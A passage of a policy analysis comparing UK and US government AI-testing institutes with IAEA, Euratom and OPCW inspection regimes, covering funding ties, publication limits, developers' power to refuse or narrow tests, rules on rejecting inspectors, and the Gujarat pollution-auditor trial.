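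OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI announced the sum as $7.5 million and called the fund one of the largest for independent alignment research. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the project, as do charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. The UK government has not given separate figures for the other three companies, so the developers' combined share could be well above a fifth.

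People affiliated with developers also sit on the project's advisory board. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The government lists Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee.

This money gives developers little influence over test results. It goes to outside researchers, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant. The sum is also small beside the £66 million that UK AISI receives from the government each year. But the institute's senior scientists mentor the grant winners, and some of those scientists also oversee evaluations. They would have reason to regret a quarrel that led a developer to stop contributing to the fund. The developers' involvement could also affect which research gets done, since an academic hoping for a grant might not propose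 a study of how OpenAI's safety claims compare with its conduct.

ABC News reports that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISSI, the American tester, more money and support. The company may think the testing is useful, or it may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator, or both.

### What partnership gains and costs

Partnership agreements have given governments a lot of access without legislation. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. UK AISI got similar access. Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. Cooperation also speeds up repairs, as when OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of learning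 of it. An inspector with a warrant might have found the same flaw, but the company's lawyers might have wanted to review the report before its engineers saw it, which could have delayed the fix.

Microsoft also argues that good tests need both companies' experience of running AI systems at scale and governments' knowledge of national security. In the United States, Microsoft and NIST will jointly develop methods, datasets and workflows for testing AI. This is efficient and should produce tests that run properly on Microsoft's models, but it also means that Microsoft will help write the tests CAISSI uses to examine those models.

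The main argument against partnership is that it makes testers reluctant to criticise developers. This could happen even to testers who care only about safety. Suppose a tester expects to find ten serious flaws in a developer's next model and get them fixed, but thinks a harsh public report on the current model has a one-in-five chance of ending the tester's access. Publishing the report would then mean two fewer flaws fixed on average. A conscientious tester might therefore withhold it, and might make the same decision the following year. Because the developer would have made no threat, there would be no document for a journalist to find.

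The best available evidence suggests that testers run little risk of losing access over some findings. OpenAI gave UK AISI extensive access to the safeguards of GPT-5.6 only months after the institute had broken those of GPT-5.5. Developers benefit from the tests, and a company that refused testers access while its rivals allowed it would have to explain why.

But developers want to hear about jailbreaks. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell, or that a company had misled the public about its safety, would harm the developer far more. Neither tester has publicly reported such a finding about an American or British company. They may have found nothing of the sort, or they may have kept quiet about it.

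### Who can silence a finding

Several parties can stop a tester's finding from reaching the public. The developer can if the agreement gives it a veto, and it always controls what goes into its own system card. The tester's managers can decide that a result is too uncertain or too sensitive to publish. Security officials can classify it, sometimes with good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. The tester's political superiors can also order it not to publish.

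Freedom of information laws are only a partial remedy. Both countries' laws exempt trade secrets and national security material. The British law also exempts information that outsiders supply in confidence, which includes most of what developers give UK AISI.

Testers can also hide a company's identity. In May 2024 UK AISI published results for five publicly available models under colour names such as Red and Purple. Readers learned that all five were easy to jailbreak, but not which companies had made them. UK AISI has since published its own accounts of hacking tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, naming both models. No law requires it to do this or stops a minister from ending the practice.

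### The American halt of June 2026

In June 2026 officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed sources cited in a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction, amid worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to the report, this was a pause while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June, and CAISSI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

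The executive order moved control of some findings to the intelligence agencies. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

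Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, on 30 June. He asked them to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". His argument was more about competition than accountability. He wrote that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISSI had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

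CAISSI was publishing again within weeks, at least about Chinese models. On 17 July NIST released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same month, CAISSI and UK AISI issued a joint assessment of another Chinese model's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). A post on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed, as did guidance on handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with difficult tasks. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad.

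These facts are easiest to reconcile if the order covers only models from American developers, or only those that developers submit under the agreements. NIST's list of CAISI posts contains no assessment of an American model since June. The order may instead have covered all models at first, with officials relaxing it for Chinese models after complaints like Budd's. The dates would allow this.

However, the list also shows that CAISI had published little about American models before the halt. The last such assessment was the American and British institutes' December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. Later reports covered DeepSeek, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a model from Moonshot AI. If the list is complete, the June order either stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish or made an existing habit official, and the absence of American assessments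 since June is consistent with both.

CAISI also has an innocent reason to publish mainly on Chinese models. Chinese developers usually release their models' weights, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and has no partner to consult about the results. American companies keep their best models closed, and CAISI gets access to them before release only on terms both sides accept.

Still, the public gets a lopsided picture. American models appear in CAISSI's publications for comparison, as in the GLM-5.2 report's chart of the most capable American and Chinese models over time. The public reports show how far behind a Chinese model is and how easily it gives in to a jailbreak, while CAISSI's findings on the weaknesses of unreleased American models stay with the government and the developer. Some of the published findings are favorable to Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment found that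 the model seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. But a tester that publishes assessments only of its country's rivals will struggle to persuade foreigners that it is neutral.

By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, doesn't need a manufacturer's permission to get a car or publish its test results. It buys new cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes ratings by make and model.

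### The White House and CAISSI

Cairncross may already have had a role in running CAISSI when he helped to halt its reports. According to Reuters, which relayed a report in The Information on 12 October, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would have been in April, when the administration chose and then dropped Collin Burns to lead the center. The White House said it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

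The center's informal reporting to a White House office, which the Associated Press described in November, makes responsibility harder to trace because on paper the center still answers to NIST's director. If the center does not publish a report, Congress can question the NIST director, but a White House adviser may have made the decision and may decline to testify.

White House control could still help the tester gain influence. CAISSI had little say in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models, and staff who answer to Cairncross and Kratsios would at least have the attention of people who make such decisions. UK AISI has similarly gained influence by briefing the prime minister, and it still publishes. Bills in Congress would give CAISSI a basis in law, but a law that did not mention publication would leave officials free to repeat the June order.

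### How the IAEA shared work with Euratom

The IAEA also has a partnership, but with another inspectorate, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which dates from a 1957 treaty. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and have a legal right to enter civil nuclear plants in the member states and check the operators' accounts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required IAEA checks as well, and in 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed a joint agreement, INFCIRC/193. Some governments elsewhere suspected that the Europeans would in effect be inspecting themselves. Japan held out for terms as good as Euratom's before it accepted its own agreement.

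Under the 1973 agreement, IAEA inspectors did part of their work by observing Euratom's, and the two bodies formed joint teams at the most sensitive plants. This wasted staff time, since two inspectors might travel to the same reactor so that one could count fuel while the other watched. By the early 1990s the IAEA had a tight budget, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had given it more urgent places to send inspectors.

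On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European energy commissioner, agreed the New Partnership Approach. Under its best-known rule, "one job, one person", a single inspector from either body would do any task that needed only one. The two inspectorates planned visits together, used common instruments and procedures, and shared laboratory work, research and training. They also replaced some visits with cameras and automatic detectors.

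The IAEA and Euratom evaluated the measurements and camera records separately and drew their own conclusions. The IAEA alone decided what to tell its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee it, about whether anyone had diverted nuclear material. It also kept its right under the 1973 agreement to make independent measurements, so it could check Euratom's work.

This can save effort without requiring blind trust. Suppose, for example, that a plant has 40 containers to measure and each inspectorate measures 20. After Euratom hands over its figures, the IAEA picks five of Euratom's 20 containers at random and measures them again. If five of Euratom's figures were false, the IAEA would have about an 81% chance of catching at least one. If only one were false, the chance would be 25%. The IAEA would measure 25 containers instead of 40, and it could recheck more of them when a single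 false figure would matter more.

Euratom was an imperfect partner because its founding treaty also requires it to help the nuclear industry grow. But it did not run the plants, and it had its own legal powers over those who did. When CAISSI and Microsoft develop tests together, CAISSI is working with a company it inspects. UK AISI and CAISSI come closer to the European arrangement when they test a model together, as they did with Kimi K3. If each keeps the right to reach and publish its own conclusions, a US order to stay silent would not bind UK AISI. The agreements with developers might still prevent it from publishing, but their terms are secret.

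The IAEA's 1972 model agreement requires it to protect commercial secrets and generally forbids it to release what it learns in a plant, so the public sees its overall conclusions about states but few details. If the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, however, its director general can tell the agency's Board, and the state cannot prevent this. The Board may then report the matter to all member states and to the UN Security Council. The state may argue its case to the Board, but it has at most one vote there. UK AISI and CAISI have no such board to report to, and the ministers and White House officials who receive their findings can keep those findings private.

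## When the inspected party may reject a tester or inspector

The inspected party has good reason to care who the inspectors are, because they may learn the layout of a secret plant or, in AI testing, how to get past a model's defences. Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, the inspectorate proposes named inspectors and the state can refuse them, a process called designation. The IAEA and the OPCW set different time limits for refusal, which affect how much harm an uncooperative state can do. The published agreements on AI testing contain no such procedure, but a developer that dislikes a test can refuse all of it, whoever would have carried it out.

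### Designation at the IAEA

Paragraphs 9 and 85 of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, set out the older of the agency's two procedures for designating inspectors. The director general writes to the state with the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts each one, and the director general may then designate those it has accepted. A state that does not reply breaks the 30-day rule, but the proposed inspector still cannot work there. The state does not have to give a reason for refusing.

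The state may also object to an inspector at any time after designation, even if it first accepted them, and the agency must then propose someone else. If the state asks the director general to withdraw a designation, there is no waiting period.

The agreement's wording also does not stop a state from rejecting an inspector after it learns who is coming. The agency's notice of a routine inspection names the inspectors and arrives at least 24 hours ahead for plants with the most sensitive material, and a week ahead for others, so a state could object before the visit. The agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice, which makes rejecting an inspector in time harder.

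If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action". The paragraph does not define that action or specify how many refusals justify a referral.

The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that many states have added to the first, treats silence as consent. Thirteen EU countries and Euratom signed the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), which follows the agency's model text, INFCIRC/540. Under Article 11, the director general announces that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the official is designated unless a rejection arrives within three months. The agency treats its letter as received seven days after sending it by registered mail, so a slow ministry cannot delay the start of that period. In the European version, only Euratom can reject an inspector,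 on behalf of all 13 countries, so a country that objects to an inspector would have to persuade Euratom to reject them.

Article 12 requires a state to issue any necessary visa within a month of a request and to make it valid for at least a year. But later objections are as easy under the Protocol as they were before. If Euratom asks the director general to withdraw a designation, the withdrawal is immediate.

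### Designation at the OPCW

Part II, section A, of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lets a state reject proposed inspectors. When the OPCW sends its list, the state must acknowledge it immediately and then has 30 days to object in writing, with or without giving a reason. Anyone it has not rejected by then counts as designated. A rejected inspector cannot take part in inspections anywhere under that state's control, and the OPCW can propose more people.

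A state may later object to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the OPCW receives it. Once the OPCW has notified the state of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone named on the team for that inspection. These rules prevent a state from waiting to learn who is on the team and then rejecting the inspector it fears most.

The director-general must refer refusals to the Executive Council if they leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the OPCW's work. This test is broader than the IAEA's, which applies to repeated refusals. A single refusal could meet the OPCW's test if the rejected inspector had a skill no other inspector had.

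States get more chances to refuse inspectors in two cases. If one country owns a plant on another's territory, both countries' procedures apply to the inspectors. For challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another, the OPCW chooses some of its routine inspectors for a separate list, which goes through the same 30-day procedure under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state could therefore accept an inspector for routine factory visits but reject the same person for challenge inspections.

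A state can delay the deadline by breaking its duty to acknowledge the list immediately, because the 30 days begin only when it does so. States can also refuse a visa, although the Convention requires them to issue one within 30 days of acknowledging the list, valid for at least two years. An inspector without a visa cannot enter while diplomats argue about the breach.

### The rules on a calendar

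Suppose the OPCW proposes ten inspectors to a state, including Ahmed, Berg and Costa. The state owns a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires at least 48 hours' notice before inspections of such plants.

| Date | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The OPCW sends the ten names, and the state acknowledges them the same day | The state has until 31 March to object |
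| 20 March | The state rejects Ahmed in writing without giving a reason | Ahmed cannot inspect there |
| 31 March | The state has not replied about the other nine | All nine count as designated |
| 10 May | The OPCW receives an objection to Berg | It takes effect on 9 June |
| 1 June | The OPCW gives notice of an inspection on 3 June and names Berg and Costa | Both may come |
| 2 June | The OPCW receives an objection to Costa | Costa may still come on 3 June, and the objection takes effect on 2 July |
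| 9 June | The objection to Berg takes effect | Berg cannot join later inspections |

The objection to Ahmed succeeds completely, and the objection to Costa comes too late for this inspection. The state objected to Berg three weeks before it received the notice, so the 30 days have not run out and Berg may still come. The OPCW might leave Berg off the team to avoid a dispute, but it does not have to.

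The rules are less clear if the OPCW gives notice on 8 June and the team arrives on 10 June, because Berg would lose designation in between. One paragraph allows only designated inspectors to carry out inspections, while another bars the state from seeking the removal of anyone named in the notice. Section A does not specify which paragraph takes priority.

Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, the same state could have kept out all ten inspectors. It could have excluded Ahmed by objecting and the other nine by not replying. Even if it had accepted those nine in March, it could have removed Berg in May and Costa on the day before the visit.

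### Iraq's ban on Americans

Iraq had no right to reject the inspectors of UNSCOM, the UN commission that was disarming it after the Gulf War. The Security Council had imposed the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and UNSCOM chose its own staff. On 29 October 1997 Iraq nevertheless announced that it would no longer accept Americans on the teams and gave those in Baghdad a week to leave.

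Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, kept sending teams that included Americans. When Iraqi officials turned the Americans away, the whole team left. On 5 November he told the Security Council that Iraq had moved equipment out of sight of UNSCOM's cameras and seemed to have tampered with some of them. The Council responded on 12 November with travel restrictions on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day, and Butler then withdrew most of his other inspectors.

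Russia negotiated a settlement, and the inspectors, including the Americans, returned on 21 November. Butler had kept control of who served on his teams, but there were almost no inspections for about a week, which gave Iraq time to move things unobserved. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, an American, complaining that it had too many Americans and Britons.

Later reports that American agents had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi military made Iraq's 1997 complaint look more credible. But a ban on all Americans would also have removed weapons specialists who had nothing to do with spying, while leaving in place citizens of other countries who were working for American intelligence.

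### Syria and the missing visa

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The OPCW doubted that Syria had declared its whole chemical weapons programme, and sent a Declaration Assessment Team to question officials, visit sites and take samples. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. The OPCW would not let Syria choose the team's members and declined to hold the next full round of talks without the expert.

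A state can normally object to an inspector under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Syria had less freedom to do so because Security Council resolution 2118 of 2013 required it to accept personnel designated by the OPCW or the UN. It could still keep the expert out by withholding a visa, without having to establish a legal right to object.

The last full round of talks in Damascus before the dispute took place in February 2021. In January 2023 the OPCW sent a smaller group for limited work, so Syria partly got its way. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that the team had raised since 2014 were still unresolved. The visa dispute was not the only cause, since Syria had given incomplete and changing answers for years before it. The new authorities let in OPCW teams in March 2025.

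Butler and the OPCW both refused to go ahead without the people the state had rejected. Butler got his whole team back within weeks, with the Security Council threatening further measures. The OPCW had less support, because Russia was protecting Syria in the Council, and it lost nearly two years. Refusing to proceed protects an inspectorate's right to choose its staff, but a state that wants no inspections may welcome the delay.

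### Iran's use of its right to object

Unlike Iraq and Syria, Iran had a legal right to reject inspectors. It signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, so its 1974 agreement with the IAEA governs the designation of inspectors. In January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 inspectors. The IAEA said it still had enough other inspectors to do the work.

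Iran removed far fewer people in 2023, but they were harder to replace. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, announced in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had withdrawn the designation of several inspectors, having recently removed another. Together they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. They had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope used in reactor fuel and bombs, and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants.

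Grossi accepted that the agreement "formally permitted" the move but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports Iran's explanation that the move was retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. This complaint was about governments and didn't accuse the inspectors of spying, leaking or doing poor work.

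The IAEA continued inspecting with its remaining staff. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) records that the removals directly and seriously affected its work, particularly at the enrichment plants. The report gives no figure for missed inspections, and an agency that loses its best specialists may still make every planned visit. The harm would then be what the remaining inspectors fail to notice, which outsiders cannot count.

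In a resolution on 5 June 2024, the Board of Governors called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. Iran replied the next day that its position would "remain as it is". Grossi visited Tehran that November, and according to the IAEA (2024), Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. France, Germany, Britain and the United States objected in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2024), that Iran had still not agreed to reverse its decision.

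In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The Board criticised Iran's removal of inspectors but does not seem to have penalised Iran for it, presumably because the agreement gave Iran the right to remove them.

A second dispute had more to do with the inspectors' own conduct. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors who visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025 took some pages of its design questionnaire back to Vienna when they should have left them in the agency's workspace at the site. The IAEA called this an oversight that it regretted and returned the pages on 26 May. On 14 August, Iran objected to the two inspectors' continued designation.

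The IAEA considered the objection unjustified because the pages, though they partly described the plant's interior, contained nothing that compromised its security, and nobody had breached confidentiality. Iran had some reason to be sensitive about such papers because the United States had bombed its nuclear plants, including Fordow, in June. But the report gives no sign that the pages reached anyone outside the agency, and losing two experienced inspectors is a severe consequence for what seems to have been a filing mistake.

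By then, who could inspect had become almost secondary. After Israel attacked in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. The agency stopped inspections again after further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026.

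The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June 2026 and had no access to any other declared facility during the reporting period. The June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged, including three reactor units at Bushehr, so damage cannot fully explain the refusal. The agency could no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium was. Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, included about 441 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran said in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable.

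In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), another joint statement, the four governments said the IAEA had no access to any declared facility between June and September and argued that safeguards obligations cannot be suspended under any circumstances. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a draft resolution before the Board asked Grossi to report the agency's concerns to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

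A designation is useless to inspectors who have no access to a plant. But if inspections resume, the agency will have to work out what happened to the uranium, and the specialists Iran removed in 2023 would be among the best people to do it.

### How AI developers can refuse a test

The three published British memoranda give developers no right to reject an individual evaluator, although the unpublished agreements might. But testing is voluntary, so a developer can decline, delay or narrow the institute's tests.

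Developers declined most tests at first. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies supported government testing of new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the main developers, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. His concern about duplication was reasonable, since ten governments each asking for two weeks with a model would delay its release or require many engineers. But the companies knew about this problem when they made their promises. Access improved soon afterwards, and by June 2024 Anthropic had let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

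Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case of delay. The company made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and gave UK AISI access only afterwards, as it confirmed to TIME that year. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. Part of the disagreement was about whether the March version counted as a release, because Google had labelled it "experimental" although millions of people could use it.

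A developer can also narrow testing by deciding which models qualify. The American agreements of 2024 covered "major new models", a phrase open to interpretation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That decision concerned the company's own safety report, and nobody has shown that a government test was due, but a developer could use the same reasoning to leave a model out of testing. A developer can also give a tester very little time, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

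A rejected tester can still examine most models after release, as any customer can. That limits the harm of a refusal, but by then the public already has the model, and the tester usually lacks the special access that developers give before release.

Few cases are documented, and the best ones date from 2024 and 2025. Access has become more regular since then, but outsiders would not necessarily learn of a refusal, because neither government publishes a list of the models it asked to test. Much more is known about Iran's refusals because the IAEA's Board receives regular reports on them.

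The EU's AI Act gives a developer much less room to refuse, since the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. The Act itself gives the provider no veto over the independent experts the Commission may appoint.

### Nationality and export controls

No developer is known to have rejected a British or American evaluator because of nationality. Nationality matters mostly because of government rules on hiring and security clearance. Competitive jobs in the US federal government generally go only to American citizens, and some tests by CAISI and other agencies take place in classified settings, which require a security clearance. The British civil service also admits citizens of Ireland and the Commonwealth and some other Europeans, but reserves certain sensitive posts for British nationals.

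Foreign testers may be more exposed to American export controls, which can restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners even inside the United States. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. A British evaluator who only sends prompts to a model normally receives answers and no technology, but one who studies the model's internal workings is more likely to receive controlled technology. If the rules covered the model, even a willing developer might need a licence before it could help the evaluator.

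The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, the company had to withdraw them on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. A British tester could have lost access during those weeks, but no public document seems to show whether UK AISI did. Anthropic might have let it keep access under a licence or exemption, or UK AISI might have had no test in progress.

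The controls do not seem to have stopped British testing of American models in general. OpenAI published its account of UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 in July, and the testing rounds before launch probably took place in June.

Whatever happened to UK AISI in June, the episode showed that the UK government could sign a binding contract with a developer such as Anthropic and still lose access because of a decision by the US government. The chemical treaty has a partly similar rule for a plant that one state owns on another's territory, where both states must accept the inspectors. But the treaty obliges both states to let inspections go ahead, and the United States has made no such promise to Britain about AI models.

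### Whether a right to object is worth having

The best argument for letting states object to inspectors is that few would accept inspections otherwise. A government that suspects an inspector of spying can remove the person quietly and still let the inspection take place. Because it doesn't have to give a reason, it can do this without revealing how it identified a spy or publicly accusing another country. If UNSCOM had had such a procedure, Iraq could have objected to inspectors it suspected of spying, but also to everyone who was good at finding hidden weapons.

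Protecting secrets is a weaker justification for rejecting an inspector, because the treaties protect them in other ways. In a challenge inspection, the state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into parts of the site. It must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is not being used for banned purposes. The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows similar arrangements, as long as they do not stop the agency from checking for undeclared nuclear material. Under the 1972 model agreement, inspectors can study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking copies home. These rules limit what inspectors see, so a state can protect its secrets without excluding an expert from the inspection.

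They do not work perfectly, as the Fordow pages showed, and they cannot make inspectors forget what they have seen. The risk is greater in AI testing because evaluators often move to another company. A developer might reasonably object to sharing the design of its safeguards with someone negotiating for a job at a competitor. It might also worry about a former employee who left after a dispute. In both cases the tester could assign someone else, but only if it knew about the conflict.

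The argument against a right to object is that inspected parties often most want to remove the inspectors who are most useful. Iran's removals in 2023 fit this pattern, whatever the motive, because they took away enrichment specialists in particular. A limit on the number of objections would not necessarily have helped, because the removals involved only a handful of inspectors. Nor would a duty to give reasons, unless somebody could reject bad ones. The OPCW's rules would have prevented last-minute objections, but the same inspectors would still have been gone after 30 days. Referring objections to the Board or the Executive Council would leave the decision to governments that may be divided.

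Government AI testing bodies have fewer staff to spare than the IAEA. If CAISI has about thirty staff across six teams, as Transformer's estimate implies, the average team has five people, and a developer that rejected two of them would remove 40% of the team. One of the two might well be the only person who knows how to attack a particular kind of safeguard.

States received the right to reject individual inspectors in exchange for giving up the right to refuse inspections, but developers have made no similar concession. If Britain or the United States let developers object to individual evaluators while testing remained voluntary, developers could shape the team as well as refuse the test, and the tester would gain little in return. The right would make more sense alongside a legal duty to admit the tester, because a developer would then have no other way to keep out someone it had good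 reason to distrust.

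## Proposals for making AI testers more independent

Some reformers want to change who chooses and pays the testers. Others want to place testers inside the companies, and several members of Congress want to give testers legal powers. The only good experimental evidence is on who chooses and pays testers, and it comes from factory pollution testing in western India.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, introduced yearly pollution audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The court tried to keep auditors honest by requiring them to renew their certificates every two years, barring them from auditing one plant more than three years in a row, and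 making them liable to lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

The system worked badly anyway. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that gave a figure paid 24,000 rupees on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

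Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
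2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

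Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. A figure just under the limit attracts little attention, and the researchers concluded that auditors had made the numbers up.

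Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new system the gap was about five points. Average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn the truth.

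Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants where the central fund paid them, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

The new system did not end false reporting, since 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. The trial could not show which change mattered most because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win customers if plants chose their own.

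### What carries over to AI

Taxpayers pay the evaluators at UK AISI and CAISI, and developers do not choose among government testers to find a lenient one. The Gujarat results are therefore weak evidence about whether these two bodies are biased. They apply more directly to private evaluators, who may soon have much more work. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes plans for mandatory AI audits in California and dozens of countries. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

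Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would stop developers from paying more for favorable results, but if developers also chose the evaluators, much of the Gujarat problem would remain, because evaluators on a flat fee would still want to be hired again.

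For government testers, the more relevant part of the trial is that plants could not dismiss their auditors. The regulator could close a plant that filed no audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Even so, around three in ten plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year. These plants usually claimed that the rule did not apply to them. A developer that decides a new model is not "major" enough to test makes much the same claim, but faces no penalty.

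Rechecks would be useful in AI testing, but harder to arrange than in pollution testing. A chimney reading has a right answer, so a second team can check it ten days later. A second team can also try to repeat a jailbreak on the same version of a model, but it is much harder to recheck a judgement that the jailbreak is serious, or a decision to leave it out of a summary.

The small number of AI tests also makes random rechecks less likely to catch false reports. Suppose an auditor files false reports on ten plants, and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked. There is an 89% chance that at least one will be rechecked. If an AI tester misreports two models in a year, the same 20% rate gives only a 36% chance. Raising that to 89% would require rechecking about two thirds of the tests. UK AISI and CAISI could recheck each other's tests if developers agreed to give both the same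 version of each model.

Random assignment is harder still. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms, while the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers. Few groups can test whether a model could help with biological weapons, and choosing randomly between two of them would do little to limit influence. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

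### Evaluators inside the companies

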